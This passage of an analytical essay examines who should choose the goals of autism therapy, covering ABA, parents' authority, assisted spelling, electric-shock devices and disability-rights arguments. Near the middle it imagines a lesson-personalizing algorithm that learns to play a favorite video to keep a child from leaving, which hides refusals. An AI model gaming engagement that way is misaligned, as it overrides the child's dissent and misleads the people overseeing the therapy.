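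The treatment had leaned this way from the start, whatever Lovaas meant by the phrase. The first-year goals included reducing stimming and building compliance. Observers who scored the children's free play counted lining up objects as self-stimulation, and play as "appropriate" only if the child used a toy for its intended purpose. They agreed on appropriate play 85% of the time, which shows that trained people can apply a definition fairly consistently, but not that a child who lines up trucks is playing wrongly. Lovaas admitted that simple toy play was hard to tell apart from self-stimulation.

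*Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* defends the outcome measures in this research as objective and standardized. It says that terms such as "recovery" referred to children who no longer met the criteria for autism, but the 1987 definition required only the IQ score and the school record. The paper also argues that objective measures make it hard to claim that these children were masking. However, a child who masked successfully could pass an IQ test and finish first grade.

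### Wolf's case for asking the people concerned

Wolf's 1978 call to measure social validity was provocative because his colleagues distrusted what people say about themselves. ABAI's *why is survey research in behavior analysis so god awful bad* (2025), a blog post from the field's international association, quotes an early expression of that distrust, the argument that getting an impotent man to say he is cured has little value because what matters is what he can do.

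The distrust had some basis, since clients may tell a therapist what the therapist hopes to hear. But counting behavior could not show which problems were socially important. ABA Technologies' *The Inception of Social-Validity Reporting in JABA* recounts that Wolf had to state the purpose of the field's new journal before its first issue in 1968, and asked his colleague Don Baer for help. Baer replied that the journal was for applying behavior analysis to problems of social importance. To identify those problems, Wolf proposed treating the opinions of the people affected as data.

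His argument matters for the dispute over goals because he was a founder of ABA, yet he accepted that technical skill alone does not entitle anyone to decide which changes are worthwhile. The profession adopted this principle but seldom applied it to goals.

*Social Validity Assessment in Social Competence Interventions for Preschool Children* reviewed 90 studies of programs that taught social skills to young children. Only 24 assessed social validity. Nineteen of those assessed effects, eight procedures and seven goals, so fewer than one in twelve of the 90 studies included a question about whether the skills were worth teaching. In autism research, parents or therapists usually provide the ratings. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* finds it troubling that successive reviews show no improvement in reporting, and proposes that journals refuse studies without such ratings.

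Researchers can consult even a child who does not speak. ABAI's study guide, *Read & Reflect*, pairs Wolf's article with a 2010 paper in which Gregory Hanley urged researchers to measure the preferences of the people who receive the treatment. In one of Hanley's methods, the child chooses between objects such as colored buttons, each of which leads to a different procedure, and the researcher counts the choices. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* cites a study by Hanley's team in which both participants, children with severe behavior disorders, preferred a treatment that included a punishment for problem behavior. Many critics would not have predicted that preference, which is a good reason to measure what children prefer. However, the child chooses among procedures for reaching a goal that adults have already set.

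The same paper suggests that providers may already measure social validity in a sense, because satisfied clients stay and new ones arrive. But young children do not choose their provider, and a family may stay because it has no alternative.

### Defense and reform inside the profession

On goals, *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* mainly argues that behavior analysts must prepare clients for the world as it is, even though that world accepts less difference than it should. The paper cites research in which observers thought poorly of people who stim, and reviews in which reducing repetitive behavior generally led to gains in play, communication and schoolwork. Its stated aim is to widen a client's options, including the option not to adapt, and the skills it recommends teaching include saying "I don't want to do that."

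The paper requires analysts to involve clients in choosing goals or, when that is impossible, their caregivers. It also insists that nobody should discount the analyst's training. For instance, a client who only wanted to get better at video games might need help identifying other goals. If the client or guardian rejects a recommendation, the analyst should listen, explain, look for goals that everyone accepts and, if that fails, refer the client elsewhere.

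This procedure is fair for an adult who can leave, but a four-year-old's objection has the same force only if a parent takes it up. The argument that a trait should be trained away because the world won't accept it is weaker, since it could justify training away any harmless trait that other people dislike.

Some behavior analysts want deeper changes. Allen, Mellon and colleagues (2024), in *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, point out that the ethics code in force until January 2022 gave clients a right to effective treatment without addressing who decides what is effective. They also report that the code did not mention social validity. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* had cited the profession's 2014 code as evidence that social validity was central, so defenders and reformers disagree about what the rules required. The current code refers to dignity, self-determination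 and assent, but Allen and colleagues are unsure whether the changes go far enough.

Mathur and colleagues give examples of how bias can affect treatment. A therapist may record "no" as noncompliance when an autistic client says it and as self-advocacy when someone else does, or may try to stop hand-flapping but ignore foot-tapping. As one remedy, they propose teaching the people around the client to accept harmless repetitive movements. Another proposal, which they attribute to Graber and Graber, is to add skills instead of removing behaviors that look autistic. That rule would exclude most programs against stimming, but a therapist could still justify training eye contact by describing it as a new skill.

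In their dialogue with critics, Mathur and colleagues asked whether ABA could respect autistic people without ceasing to be ABA. Nick Chown and Elsa Suckle, who study autism from a critical perspective, answered that it could, because its principles apply to anyone's behavior. They objected to current practice, which they said fails, for example, to distinguish a meltdown caused by sensory overload from a tantrum. They also asked whether support for autistic people could develop more freely without what they called ABA's monopoly in the United States. Gentler methods do not answer that objection, which concerns power, because an analyst who adopts every reform can still write the plan and decide which refusals count.

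### Who sets goals in practice

The case for professional standards assumes that a trained analyst studies a child and selects goals on their merits. But registered behavior technicians, whose training course lasts 40 hours, provide much of the direct care. In the United States, the analysts who supervise them choose goals within limits set by insurers and employers.

Lovaas gave funders a financial reason to pay for treatment. He estimated that a full-time special-education teacher for two years would cost $40,000, compared with nearly $2 million for a lifetime in an institution. Advocates later won laws requiring insurers to cover autism treatment. From 2003 to 2017, the number of certified behavior analysts grew about twelvefold in states with such laws and threefold in the others, according to Allen and colleagues.

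Insurers generally pay for care that is medically necessary, so a treatment plan must identify a deficit in the patient and show progress in reducing it. Allen and colleagues argue that these requirements have tied most American ABA to a medical model in which clients must normalize even harmless behavior. A goal such as teaching classmates to tolerate hand-flapping is hard to justify as treatment for one patient's deficits. Yet all three groups in the New Zealand and Australian survey put changing what the surrounding adults do first.

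Billing by the hour adds a second pressure, because intensive therapy brings providers more reimbursement than other approaches do, according to CEPR's *pocketing money meant for kids*. Medicaid and CHIP, the public insurance programs for people on low incomes and for children, spent $1.94 billion on ABA in 2021 and $10.1 billion in 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *Medicaid and CHIP Paid $10.1 Billion for ABA Services in 2025* (2026). Spending grew faster than the number of autistic children receiving ABA, which rose by between 67% and 189%, depending on the published figure.

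Brown University's *Private equity firms acquired more than 500 autism centers in past decade* (2026) describes a study that found 574 centers owned by private equity firms, concentrated in states with more diagnoses and fewer limits on insurance coverage. Disability Scoop's *Private Equity Increasingly Taking Over Autism Therapy Centers* (2026) reports that the centers operated in 42 states and that the firms had bought most of them within four years.

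The Wall Street Journal compared five such chains with local competitors, using Medicaid bills from 2024. EconoTimes reports that the chains together billed 29% more hours per patient each week. One chain's average was 94% above its competitors' in Arizona, although another chain billed fewer hours than its local competitors. Former employees of several large chains described pressure to keep schedules long. The companies disputed this and said children's clinical needs determine the hours. Billing records cannot show whether a particular child got the right amount, but need alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 94%.

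Private centers often urge parents to accept as many hours of applied behavior analysis (ABA) as possible, up to 40 a week, whatever the child's age or needs, according to *Questioning the growing use of an autism therapy that may be ineffective* (Feldscher, 2026), a Harvard article about reporting by the news site The 74. The article quotes Ari Ne'eman, a Harvard health policy researcher who argues that ABA is crowding out more effective treatments. In March 2026, the providers' trade council responded to such criticism by saying that its guidelines do not call for 40 hours for every child and that intensive treatment helps some children.

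Long schedules can also settle questions about goals that nobody has openly discussed. LaDeana Thompkins told the Journal that her family tried to cut her son's schedule of roughly 40 hours a week so he could attend kindergarten. The company disputed parts of her account and said it supports families who choose school. Either way, the number of therapy hours affected whether the boy would spend his day with other children, one of the things therapy is supposed to make possible.

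Insurers have started to demand results. In *Autism Care Should be Measured by Outcomes, Not Hours*, a column published by an insurers' association, Witchey (2026) argues that a plan for intensive treatment should explain why the child needs the hours, what meaningful improvement to expect and how to measure it. The demand is sensible, even though insurers save money when hours fall. But it leaves open which outcome to choose, so a program that reduced stimming on schedule could satisfy an insurer as easily as one that taught a child to ask for help.

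In August 2026, the federal agency that runs Medicaid advised states to check whether intensive schedules leave each child enough time for school, rest and family life, but the advice created no new requirements. The Wall Street Journal's *Parents Are ‘Flying Blind’ in an Exploding Autism-Therapy Industry* reported in November 2026 that ABA had become the default treatment, that its quality varied and that parents got little guidance. Parents must decide whether to accept a provider's plan, often soon after a diagnosis and with no way to compare its goals with another provider's.

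## The case for parents and guardians

Parents usually have the final say over a therapy plan, because a young child cannot legally consent to one. Defenders of this arrangement think it is also morally right. A three-year-old cannot say what she wants to be able to do at thirty, so an adult has to choose for her, and her parents know her best. They can tell a tired cry from a frightened one. They will also live with the results for decades, whereas a therapist may change jobs within a year.

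In some families, the need for parents to make decisions never ends. A 30-year-old man who injures himself and has no reliable way to communicate depends on other people's decisions as much as a toddler does. In the United States, parents lose their automatic authority when a child turns 18, and many then ask a court to make them legal guardians.

The National Council on Severe Autism (NCSA), an American advocacy group, speaks for many of these families. Opar (2019) reported in *New group faces backlash over its goals for severe autism* that the group's launch exposed a deep disagreement over who should represent autistic people. NCSA's president, Jill Escher, writes that like-minded advocates across the country felt abandoned by a mainstream that had turned away from severely disabled children. In a 2025 survey that NCSA (2026) cites, 63% of 1,289 family caregivers had faced a behavioral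 crisis and 79% had been refused service because the case was "too severe". Only 12% had a plan for their child's care once they could no longer provide it. An advocacy group's survey probably attracts families in serious trouble, so the percentages may not hold for all caregivers.

These parents object to spokespeople whose lives are very different from their children's. Alison Singer, who runs the Autism Science Foundation and has an adult daughter with severe autism, says in the Child Mind Institute's *What Is Profound Autism?* that people with the diagnosis can have "absolutely nothing in common with each other". Judy Singer, whose thesis helped to start the neurodiversity movement, said in an interview quoted in *Neurodiversity: A Behavior Analyst's Perspective* (2025), "I can't speak for severe autism." *They Really Save Us From Ourselves* discusses work by McCoy and colleagues, who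 call the problem "partial representation", in which policymakers treat one part of a community, such as autistic adults with few support needs, as if it stood for everyone.

The surveys of autistic adults described earlier support this complaint, since they reached hardly anyone who does not speak. Those adults may not know what a nonspeaking child needs, but the complaint does not show that the child's parents know better.

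### Where "profound autism" came from

In 2013, the American diagnostic manual merged several autism conditions into one. NCSA argues that people with the greatest needs almost disappeared from research as a result. The group cites a review of studies published in 2016, in which about 6% of autistic participants had an intellectual disability and 2% spoke little or not at all. Estimates at the time suggested that around half of all autistic people had an intellectual disability.

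In 2021 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed "profound autism" as an administrative term, to help officials and researchers plan for the people it describes. Catherine Lord, a member of the commission, told The Transmitter that the main purpose was to point out that these people exist and need different services. The commission advised against using the label before about age eight. In its American dataset, 15 of the 18 adolescents who met the criteria at age 12 still did at 23, which suggests that the category identifies lasting needs, although the sample is tiny.

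The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an organization run by autistic people, opposes the category, arguing that it revives the old "functioning labels" under a new name. Critics of those labels have long said that "low-functioning" leads others to overlook a person's abilities and "high-functioning" leads them to overlook a person's needs. If an official label implies that someone cannot understand much, people may stop asking what that person wants.

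Parents had little part in the consensus definition published in June 2026, although Alison Singer was on the steering committee. In the first survey round by Siegel and colleagues, 59 of the 70 respondents were clinicians or researchers, and only seven identified primarily as family members.

Two months earlier, in April 2026, a US government panel had adopted a different definition. The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee advises the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had replaced much of its membership. It voted to define profound autism by minimal or absent functional speech and a need for near-constant supervision, with no reference to IQ, according to Disability Scoop's *Government Panel Recommends Adopting 'Profound Autism' Label* (2026). The committee left out IQ because tests can underestimate people who cannot speak. NCSA replied that a low IQ had been only one of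 two ways to qualify, and that 42.7% of the children in the CDC's count had qualified through IQ alone. Under the new wording, a boy who talks in sentences but has an IQ of 40 and cannot safely be left alone would no longer qualify.

The committee then approved a strategic plan for autism research, and twelve organizations that often disagree protested together. In their joint statement (Autism Society, 2026), they reported that nearly half of the public comments, about 4,100 pages, reached members only the day before the meeting. ASAN and the Profound Autism Alliance both signed. They disagree about the category of profound autism, but both wanted the committee to read the comments before deciding.

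### Two standards for deciding on another's behalf

Courts and hospitals use two main standards for decisions that one person makes for another. Under the *best interests* standard, the decider asks which option would do the person the most good overall. Under *substituted judgment*, the decider asks what the person would choose if able to, based on their known wishes and values. A daughter who refuses a blood transfusion for her unconscious father because he is a devout Jehovah's Witness is using substituted judgment, even if she thinks the transfusion would be good for him.

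Substituted judgment is easiest to apply to adults who once had settled views. Courts have also tried to apply it to people who could never make such decisions, though this takes imagination. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukemia and a profound intellectual disability. Most patients who can choose accept chemotherapy, but the court reasoned that Saikewicz would have suffered the side effects without understanding why, and it approved withholding the treatment.

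Sam, an imaginary six-year-old, can illustrate how the two standards would apply. He does not speak, bites his forearm hard enough to break the skin, and flaps his hands.

Under the best-interests standard, the biting is an easy case. It causes wounds and infections, and stopping it would be good for Sam on almost any account of a good life. His parents would have a doctor look for pain, such as a toothache, then note what happens before each bite and teach him to hand over a card when he needs a break. The flapping is a harder case because it injures nobody and seems to please him, but other children may avoid him because of it. The standard does not specify how much acceptance by other children is worth. Two couples who both sincerely sought Sam's good could therefore disagree about whether to allow a program against flapping.

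Under substituted judgment, Sam's parents would look for signs of what he wants. His biting himself is weak evidence that he wants to go on biting, particularly if he cries afterward and brings his mother the bandages. He would probably want the cause to go away. That favors treating the tooth or turning off a noisy fan over holding his arms down, which he fights. He flaps his hands while laughing at a garden hose and pulls away when an aunt holds them still, which suggests he would want to keep flapping.

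The two standards lead to the same goal for the biting, but substituted judgment protects the flapping more. Its weakness is that Sam's parents supply nearly all the evidence and could mistake their own wishes for his. A sensible compromise would be to use best interests for serious harm and Sam's apparent preferences for the rest. The objective would then count bites that leave a mark and exclude flapping. A program that scored both as "repetitive behavior" could report progress when he was flapping less but biting as much as ever.

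### How well parents speak for their children

Researchers can test parents' judgment when the autistic person can also answer. Hong, Bishop-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2016) obtained three ratings of quality of life for 60 autistic adults: the adult's own, the mother's opinion, and the mother's estimate of what her son or daughter would say. The mothers' estimates came closer than their opinions to the adults' own ratings. Adults who were more stressed or frequently bullied rated their own quality of life lower, while the mothers' opinions depended more on the adults' physical health and independence in daily tasks.

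Parents may therefore answer "How is she doing?" differently from "How would she say she is doing?" Anyone who collects parents' reports, including the developer of an app for autistic children, should probably ask both. Parents' answers can't be checked this way against the views of people who cannot answer a questionnaire, and parents' authority matters most for those people. Evidence from medicine is another reason for modesty about how well parents can speak for their children. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled studies in which relatives and other stand-ins predicted a patient's treatment choices, and the predictions were right 68% of the time.

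Parents also have interests of their own. A mother who has not slept through the night for years has good reason to want a quieter child, and her exhaustion affects the child too. But a program may list her goal as the child's. If the child screams at night because his stomach hurts, rewarding silence would let her sleep and leave him in pain. It would be more honest to list "the parents get six hours of sleep" as a separate goal. A night nurse or respite care could meet it without changing the child, and NCSA itself endorses more respite care.

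Parents' groups reply that autistic adults can misjudge a child as well. An autistic woman who hated eye-contact drills may assume that a nonspeaking boy hates his picture-card lessons too, even though he runs to fetch the cards. This is a fair point, and it limits how much weight a shared diagnosis should carry. But she may recognize something his parents cannot, such as the pain a buzzing light causes. Her knowledge is most useful as a suggestion to check against the boy's own behavior, for example by turning off the light to see how he reacts.

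Parents disagree with one another, too. For *Parent perspectives on services available to autistic children in Canada*, Caven, Hamdani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 87 parents about ABA, occupational therapy and speech-language therapy. Of the 77 who answered the questions about ABA, 31% agreed that its goals fit their values and 49% disagreed. The figures for its methods were almost the same. For occupational therapy, 78% agreed with the goals, and for speech-language therapy, 86% did.

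| Parents' acceptability score for ABA (0–64) | Median |
|---|---|
| All who answered | 28 |
| Child had received ABA | 30 |
| Child had not received ABA | 25.5 |

Parents with direct experience of ABA were a little more favorable, but their views varied widely, and the middle half of their scores spanned 18 points. One parent praised how quickly ABA had worked after occupational and speech therapy had achieved little. Another wrote that it teaches children "that it is not ok to be who they are". Some parents had formed their opinions by listening to autistic adults, so the two groups' views are not fully independent.

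The true split among Canadian parents could be quite different, because the sample was small, mostly well-off and self-selected, and an earlier survey in Ontario had found that 80% of parents would choose ABA for their child. Still, the survey shows that letting parents decide would produce opposite objectives for similar children in different families.

### Refusal as evidence

A child who cannot answer questions can still show assent or dissent through behavior, such as pushing a toy away to refuse it. Sam might show dissent by turning his head away, leaving the table, going limp, or losing interest in a game he usually loves. These signs differ between children, so the adults who know Sam best should list his before the program starts. This is one of the most valuable uses of parents' knowledge, because it helps other people understand the child when the parents aren't there.

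A workable rule would have four steps:

1. Offer the activity alongside a real alternative, such as free play.
2. Stop as soon as a listed sign appears, without coaxing.
3. Record what Sam was doing and what happened just before.
4. After several refusals, change the activity or reconsider the goal.

The record helps show what Sam objects to. If he leaves only when the room is loud, he is probably objecting to the noise. If he leaves every eye-contact session, whoever runs it and wherever it takes place, he is more likely objecting to the eye contact.

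Some of a child's refusals cannot be final. If Sam fights having his teeth brushed, a parent can reasonably insist. But the parent should then state what harm overriding him would prevent, use the mildest method available and set a date to review the decision. Requiring ten seconds of eye contact would be hard to justify by this standard.

Therapy can train a child to stop dissenting, which seriously weakens dissent as evidence. If adults ignore his protests for months, he may stop protesting, and the decline will look like growing contentment. Someone should therefore also check whether he comes to sessions willingly when he is free to do something else.

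A therapy robot or tablet could follow the same rule. It would show a large stop button at all times and end the activity when the child pressed it or walked off. It would not ask the child to continue, offer a bonus for staying or take away a streak for leaving. An adult could restart the activity only after entering a reason, and a log of refusals and restarts would go to the family and to someone who does not profit from longer sessions. If an algorithm personalizes the lessons, its reward should not include session length. Otherwise it could learn to play a favorite video just as the child is about to leave, and the log would show fewer refusals. Developers should also treat a child's silence as ambiguous, because a camera system trained mostly on non-autistic faces might mistake a distressed child's blank expression for calm.

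### The dispute over assisted spelling

Some families believe their children can say far more than their behavior suggests. In assisted spelling, a nonspeaking person picks out letters on a board or keyboard while a helper, often a parent, holds it or gives prompts. In facilitated communication, the oldest form, the helper usually touches the person. Newer forms, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, generally do not involve touch.

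*MAHA's treatments for autism* (Allen, 2026) describes Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old who cannot talk and who types while her mother, Virginia Breen, holds the keyboard. Bonker campaigns for public agencies to pay for training in the method. If the words are hers, no one has a better claim to a say in her goals. But if they come from her mother, consulting both women means counting the mother's opinion twice.

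In the standard test of authorship, a researcher shows the speller one picture and the helper another, then asks what the speller saw. In controlled tests of facilitated communication, the typed answer tended to name the helper's picture. ASHA, the main association of the American speech-language profession, states in its *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026) that controlled research, most recently a study published in July 2026, has not shown that the speller is the author. ASHA supports letterboards and typing when someone can verify who is writing.

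Supporters rely on other kinds of evidence. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) tracked the eyes of nine letterboard users and found that they usually looked at the next letter before pointing to it. Critics answered that people following a helper's cues might do the same, and that the study did not ask questions whose answers the helper didn't know. *Autistic people are humans, not horses, hope this helps* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) cites evidence that at least some users go on to communicate without a helper. That is a good reason to believe those people, but it cannot show who is writing in other cases. Some professionals have also changed their minds, including the speech-language pathologist Barry Prizant, who first encountered facilitated communication in 1991 and describes moving from doubt to acceptance in *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2026).

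Officials have become more supportive while the scientific dispute continues. In July 2026, California's State Council on Developmental Disabilities adopted its *Policy on Inclusive Communications*, which backs spelling and typing and favors public funding for communication support. The federal committee wrote in its draft plan that access to a method should not have to wait for randomized trials. ASHA warned that such a policy could pressure hospitals to accept a helper's words as a patient's consent, and NCSA asked for the same standard of evidence that the plan applies to other treatments.

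Parents are on both sides here too. Amy Lutz, whose son has profound autism, argues in *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2025) that many parents find it hard to give up the hope of an "intact mind" hidden behind the disability. She sympathizes deeply with that hope but thinks it is mistaken in cases like her son's.

The evidence so far favors the skeptics of helper-dependent spelling, though there may be individual exceptions. The fairest policy would therefore be to test each speller, gently and more than once, by asking about something the helper does not know. Many supporters find such tests insulting, and a nervous person may fail one. But skipping the test risks attributing another person's wishes to the speller, including wishes about medical treatment. AI communication aids raise a similar problem. If a tablet turns two taps into a polished paragraph, someone needs to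 check how much of it the user meant.

### The Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Center, a residential center in Canton, Massachusetts, is the most extreme test of parents' authority. It is the only US institution known to use electric shocks to control behavior, and its patients include autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2024), which defends the practice, staff respond to a dangerous behavior specified in advance, such as head-banging, with a two-second shock to the skin. The foundation says that most of these patients improve with rewards and other positive methods, and that clinicians request the shock device when those methods are not enough. PureSource News reports that 54 of 347 residents receive shocks, and that the center's director accepts that the shocks are painful.

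For each patient, the family must agree to the shocks and a judge must approve them. Massachusetts courts apply substituted judgment, so the judge must conclude that the patient would accept the shocks if able to decide. Some parents believe the device saved their children from grave injury or heavy sedation, and several joined the center's lawsuit against a federal ban, as Science-Based Medicine notes. Other parents have fought the center. Cheryl McCollins sued after her teenage son received 30 shocks in seven hours, and the case settled in 2012, according to Fortune (2021).

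The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the devices for this use in 2020, citing burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks. A federal appeals court overturned the ban in 2021. Disability Scoop's *Court Won't Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) explains that the judges objected to banning one use of a device that remained legal for others. Congress later confirmed that the FDA could ban a device for a single use, and the agency proposed a new ban in March 2024. Disability Scoop's *FDA Under Pressure To Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2024) quotes a letter urging the agency to finalize it, from groups including ASAN, the American Academy of Pediatrics and Autism Speaks.

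Parents' consent is weaker evidence here than it first appears, because many of these families had tried other places, and a parent whose only alternative is a locked ward may agree to almost anything. The patient's objections can't protect him either, because the shock is meant to work by being something he wants to avoid. A judge sees one patient at a time and hears mostly from people who already favor the treatment, whereas a regulator can compare outcomes across patients and with those of similar people elsewhere, where staff manage without shocks. Outside limits on what parents may approve seem justified for a treatment this painful, even if the parents are loving and well informed.

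The FDA expected to issue its final rule in May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices Used On People With Developmental Disabilities* (2026). JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* reported that the month ended without a decision. The FDA appears not to have issued a final ban by early December 2026, so the center can still use the devices if a family agrees and a judge approves.

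## The disability rights case

ASAN opposes the Rotenberg Center's shocks, but it also opposes many programs that use nothing harsher than praise and toys. Its position depends on a wider argument about who may decide that an autistic person's behavior needs to change:

1. Many traits that therapists target, such as hand-flapping and avoiding eye contact, harm no one.
2. The distress surrounding these traits comes largely from other people's reactions.
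3. Changing the autistic person to suit those reactions puts the cost on the wrong party.
4. The comfort of non-autistic observers therefore cannot define success.
5. Autistic people should have authority over what does.

Someone could accept the first four steps and reject the last. A pediatrician might agree that strangers' comfort is a poor standard and still think that doctors should choose a better one. Advocates therefore need further reasons for giving autistic people the authority to choose the standard. They argue that autistic people live with the consequences of therapy and understand aspects of autistic life that outsiders often get wrong.

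### Sinclair and Dawson

Jim Sinclair, an autistic activist, made an early version of the argument to parents at a conference in Toronto. In *Don't Mourn for Us*, Sinclair (1993) told them that their grief after a diagnosis was for the typical child they had expected, and that they should not take it out on the child they had. Sinclair argued that autism colors every sensation, thought and relationship and is not a shell with a normal child inside, so parents who wish it away are wishing for a different child. Sinclair saw the real tragedy as the fact that "your world has no place for us to be."

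If nobody can separate a person from their autism, "recovery" is a disturbing goal. The claim is less helpful for judging smaller goals, because a girl who learns to use the toilet is plainly still the same girl. Sinclair's other argument applies more widely. Parents who get no response often conclude that their child cannot relate to anyone, when parent and child may not share the same signals, like two people without a common language. Sinclair's argument included children who would never speak and would need care all their lives.

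Michelle Dawson, an autistic Canadian researcher, criticized the profession in *The Misbehaviour of Behaviourists* (2004). She accepts that behavioral methods teach all kinds of children basic skills, but objects when therapists use them to remove behavior that may be useful to an autistic person, such as rocking, or to impose behavior that may be painful or useless, such as eye contact. She writes that someone should first have asked which behaviors to treat, but that the field simply adopted the goal of making autistic children indistinguishable from their peers.

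Dawson describes a blind boy without at first saying that he is blind. He makes no eye contact, never points, arranges objects in rigid ways and reacts badly to small changes, so he seems an obvious candidate for ABA. His blindness makes sense of these habits, and drilling him in pointing would be absurd. The example is a good reason to find out what a habit does for someone before trying to remove it, though it does not prove that every autistic habit has a purpose.

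She also recounts telling the director of a treatment program that she flapped her hands. When she pointed out that blind people may wave white canes in public, he answered, "but they're blind." By her account, he accepted blindness but not autism as a reason for behaving differently in public.

### Ne'eman's case against rewarding "passing"

Ari Ne'eman, a co-founder of ASAN, applied the argument to the measures researchers use to judge therapy. In *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote "Passing"* (2021), he objects to giving a program credit for "passing", an older term that covers masking. He writes that critics currently have to show that a trait does not need suppressing. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that clinicians would leave a trait alone unless changing it was necessary to prevent harm and was the least onerous way for the autistic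 person to prevent it.

Head-banging meets the first condition, but a therapist must still ask whether treating an ear infection would stop it with less strain on the child. Avoiding eye contact usually fails it. Some therapists reply that a child who looks away misses social information. Ne'eman answers that autistic people often have other ways to show attention and may learn less from faces than others do. Many find eye contact difficult, so enforcing it could use up the concentration they need for the conversation.

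Training typical behavior also takes time and effort that the person could have spent on something else. Ne'eman warns that pursuing a typical appearance often interferes with more meaningful goals. ASAN's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021), ethical guidance that draws on autistic people's writing about services, gives practical examples. General social skills lessons are little help to someone who cannot use the bus because of the noise or the planning involved. A job applicant may benefit somewhat from them but will also need help with the application itself.

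Autistic people who choose their own goals often choose ones that aren't about social behavior. In *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism*, Brosnan and Camilleri (2025) report that many adults who used their goal-setting app wanted to gain a skill or complete a task. The two researchers helped develop the app and are promoting it, but they have no obvious stake in which goals users pick.

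Ne'eman's main example of a bad measure is a questionnaire about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that researchers adapted for autistic children. People with OCD generally find their compulsions distressing, but autistic people generally repeat things for pleasure or to calm themselves. The adapted scale, the CYBOCS-ASD, counts hand-flapping, lining up objects, rereading favorite books and drawing objects of special interest. Clinical trials, including a 2019 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, have used it as their main measure of success. A drug could improve a boy's score just by dulling his enthusiasm for drawing trains.

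Ne'eman suggests that researchers either keep only the scale's items that describe intrinsically harmful behavior, or use the whole scale to describe autism, with clear instructions never to use it to judge progress. He also wants autistic people to help write new measures. As a precedent, he cites the 2013 revision of the American diagnostic manual, in which advocates helped remove wording that implicitly encouraged clinicians to suppress special interests.

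Ne'eman's test would be easy to apply to behavior-shaping AI. Before a trait could lower a user's score, the developer would have to name the harm it causes and explain why no easier remedy would work. But the test depends heavily on what counts as harm. Suppose classmates beat up a boy for flapping his hands, and flapping less might prevent the injury. Ne'eman considers it unethical to enforce a typical appearance solely to avoid stigma, though he accepts that an autistic person may choose to pass as non-autistic in a particular situation. He would presumably say that the school should stop the bullies instead. The boy's parents may agree and still wonder what to do if the school fails to stop the bullying.

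A set of slides, *ABA, Autism Interventions and Ethics*, proposes a simpler check, which is to ask whether people would consider the treatment ethical if someone did it to a non-autistic person. Few parents would accept 30 hours a week of training to stop a non-autistic child from twirling her hair. The check works well for exposing double standards but poorly for judging help that only some people need, such as teaching a ten-year-old to use a speech device.

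*Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2020) goes further than Ne'eman and argues that ABA inherently violates children's interests in autonomy. This claim seems too broad, since teaching a child to say "no" or ask for a break gives the child more control. It applies much better to programs that train children out of harmless habits.

### The social model and its limits

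The claim that distress comes largely from other people's reactions owes much to the social model of disability. Physically disabled activists in Britain developed its strong form in the 1970s. They separated impairment, such as paralyzed legs, from disability, which they defined as the exclusion that society adds. If a wheelchair user cannot get into a library, the steps disable her, and a ramp solves the problem without changing her legs.

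Similarly, if a student has a meltdown every day under harsh classroom lights, ASAN would change the lights before trying to teach the student to tolerate them. It also objects to requiring people to undergo ABA for sensitivity to fluorescent lighting before Medicaid will pay to replace the lamps.

The strong social model does not easily explain difficulties that would remain in a considerate society. Dwyer (2022), in *The Neurodiversity Approach(es)*, gives the example of someone who has trouble managing time even with scheduling apps and accommodations. He also cites critics who point out that if society alone causes disability, nobody has a reason to prevent disabling injuries. Even Michael Oliver, a prominent advocate of the model, came to regard it as a political tool rather than a complete theory.

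Dwyer prefers to see disability as an interaction between a person and their surroundings. For example, very sensitive hearing becomes disabling when someone has to put up with distressing noise. Earplugs or a quieter room might help. In choosing between changing the person and changing the surroundings, he would pick whichever most improves the person's quality of life, regardless of what caused the problem.

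Yet Dwyer also rejects programs that aim to make people more typical, even if their supporters argue that this would increase well-being. This is in tension with using quality of life as the standard, since evidence that a particular kind of normalization improved quality of life should then count. A defender could argue that the ban is a safeguard, needed because therapists have too often mistaken observers' relief for the client's well-being. That is a reasonable argument for requiring strong evidence, but it doesn't show that such evidence could never exist.

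### Is disability a mere difference?

In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes someone unlike the majority, much as being gay does, but does not by itself make them worse off. She accepts that a disability can be bad in some respects, or bad overall for a particular person, but rejects the rival "bad-difference" view that disabled people would still tend to be worse off in a society without prejudice. She relies heavily on the testimony of disabled people who value their lives as they are. Her theory covers only physical disability, so extending it to autism requires further argument.

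Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu replied in *Disability and Mere Difference* (2016). They argued that if being deaf is no worse than hearing, it becomes hard to explain why deafening a baby would be wrong. Barnes had already answered that causing a disability can still be wrong because adjusting to a new body is hard and because people should not make drastic changes to someone else's body without consent. Kahane and Savulescu found these answers inadequate because a baby has no settled way of life to lose, and a general rule against interference would also count against curing a baby, which most people consider good.

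Their objection is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that no disability is bad in itself. It weakens the argument about therapy goals much less, because that argument requires only that particular traits be harmless. In earlier work, Kahane and Savulescu defined a disability as a stable trait that reduces a person's well-being in their circumstances, excluding the effects of prejudice. If hand-flapping harms a person only by attracting ridicule, it is not a disability by their definition either. They and the advocates would be more likely to disagree about constant sensory pain or an inability to communicate. A developer deciding whether an app should penalize hand-flapping therefore doesn't have to decide whether autism as a whole is good or bad.

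### Whose testimony counts

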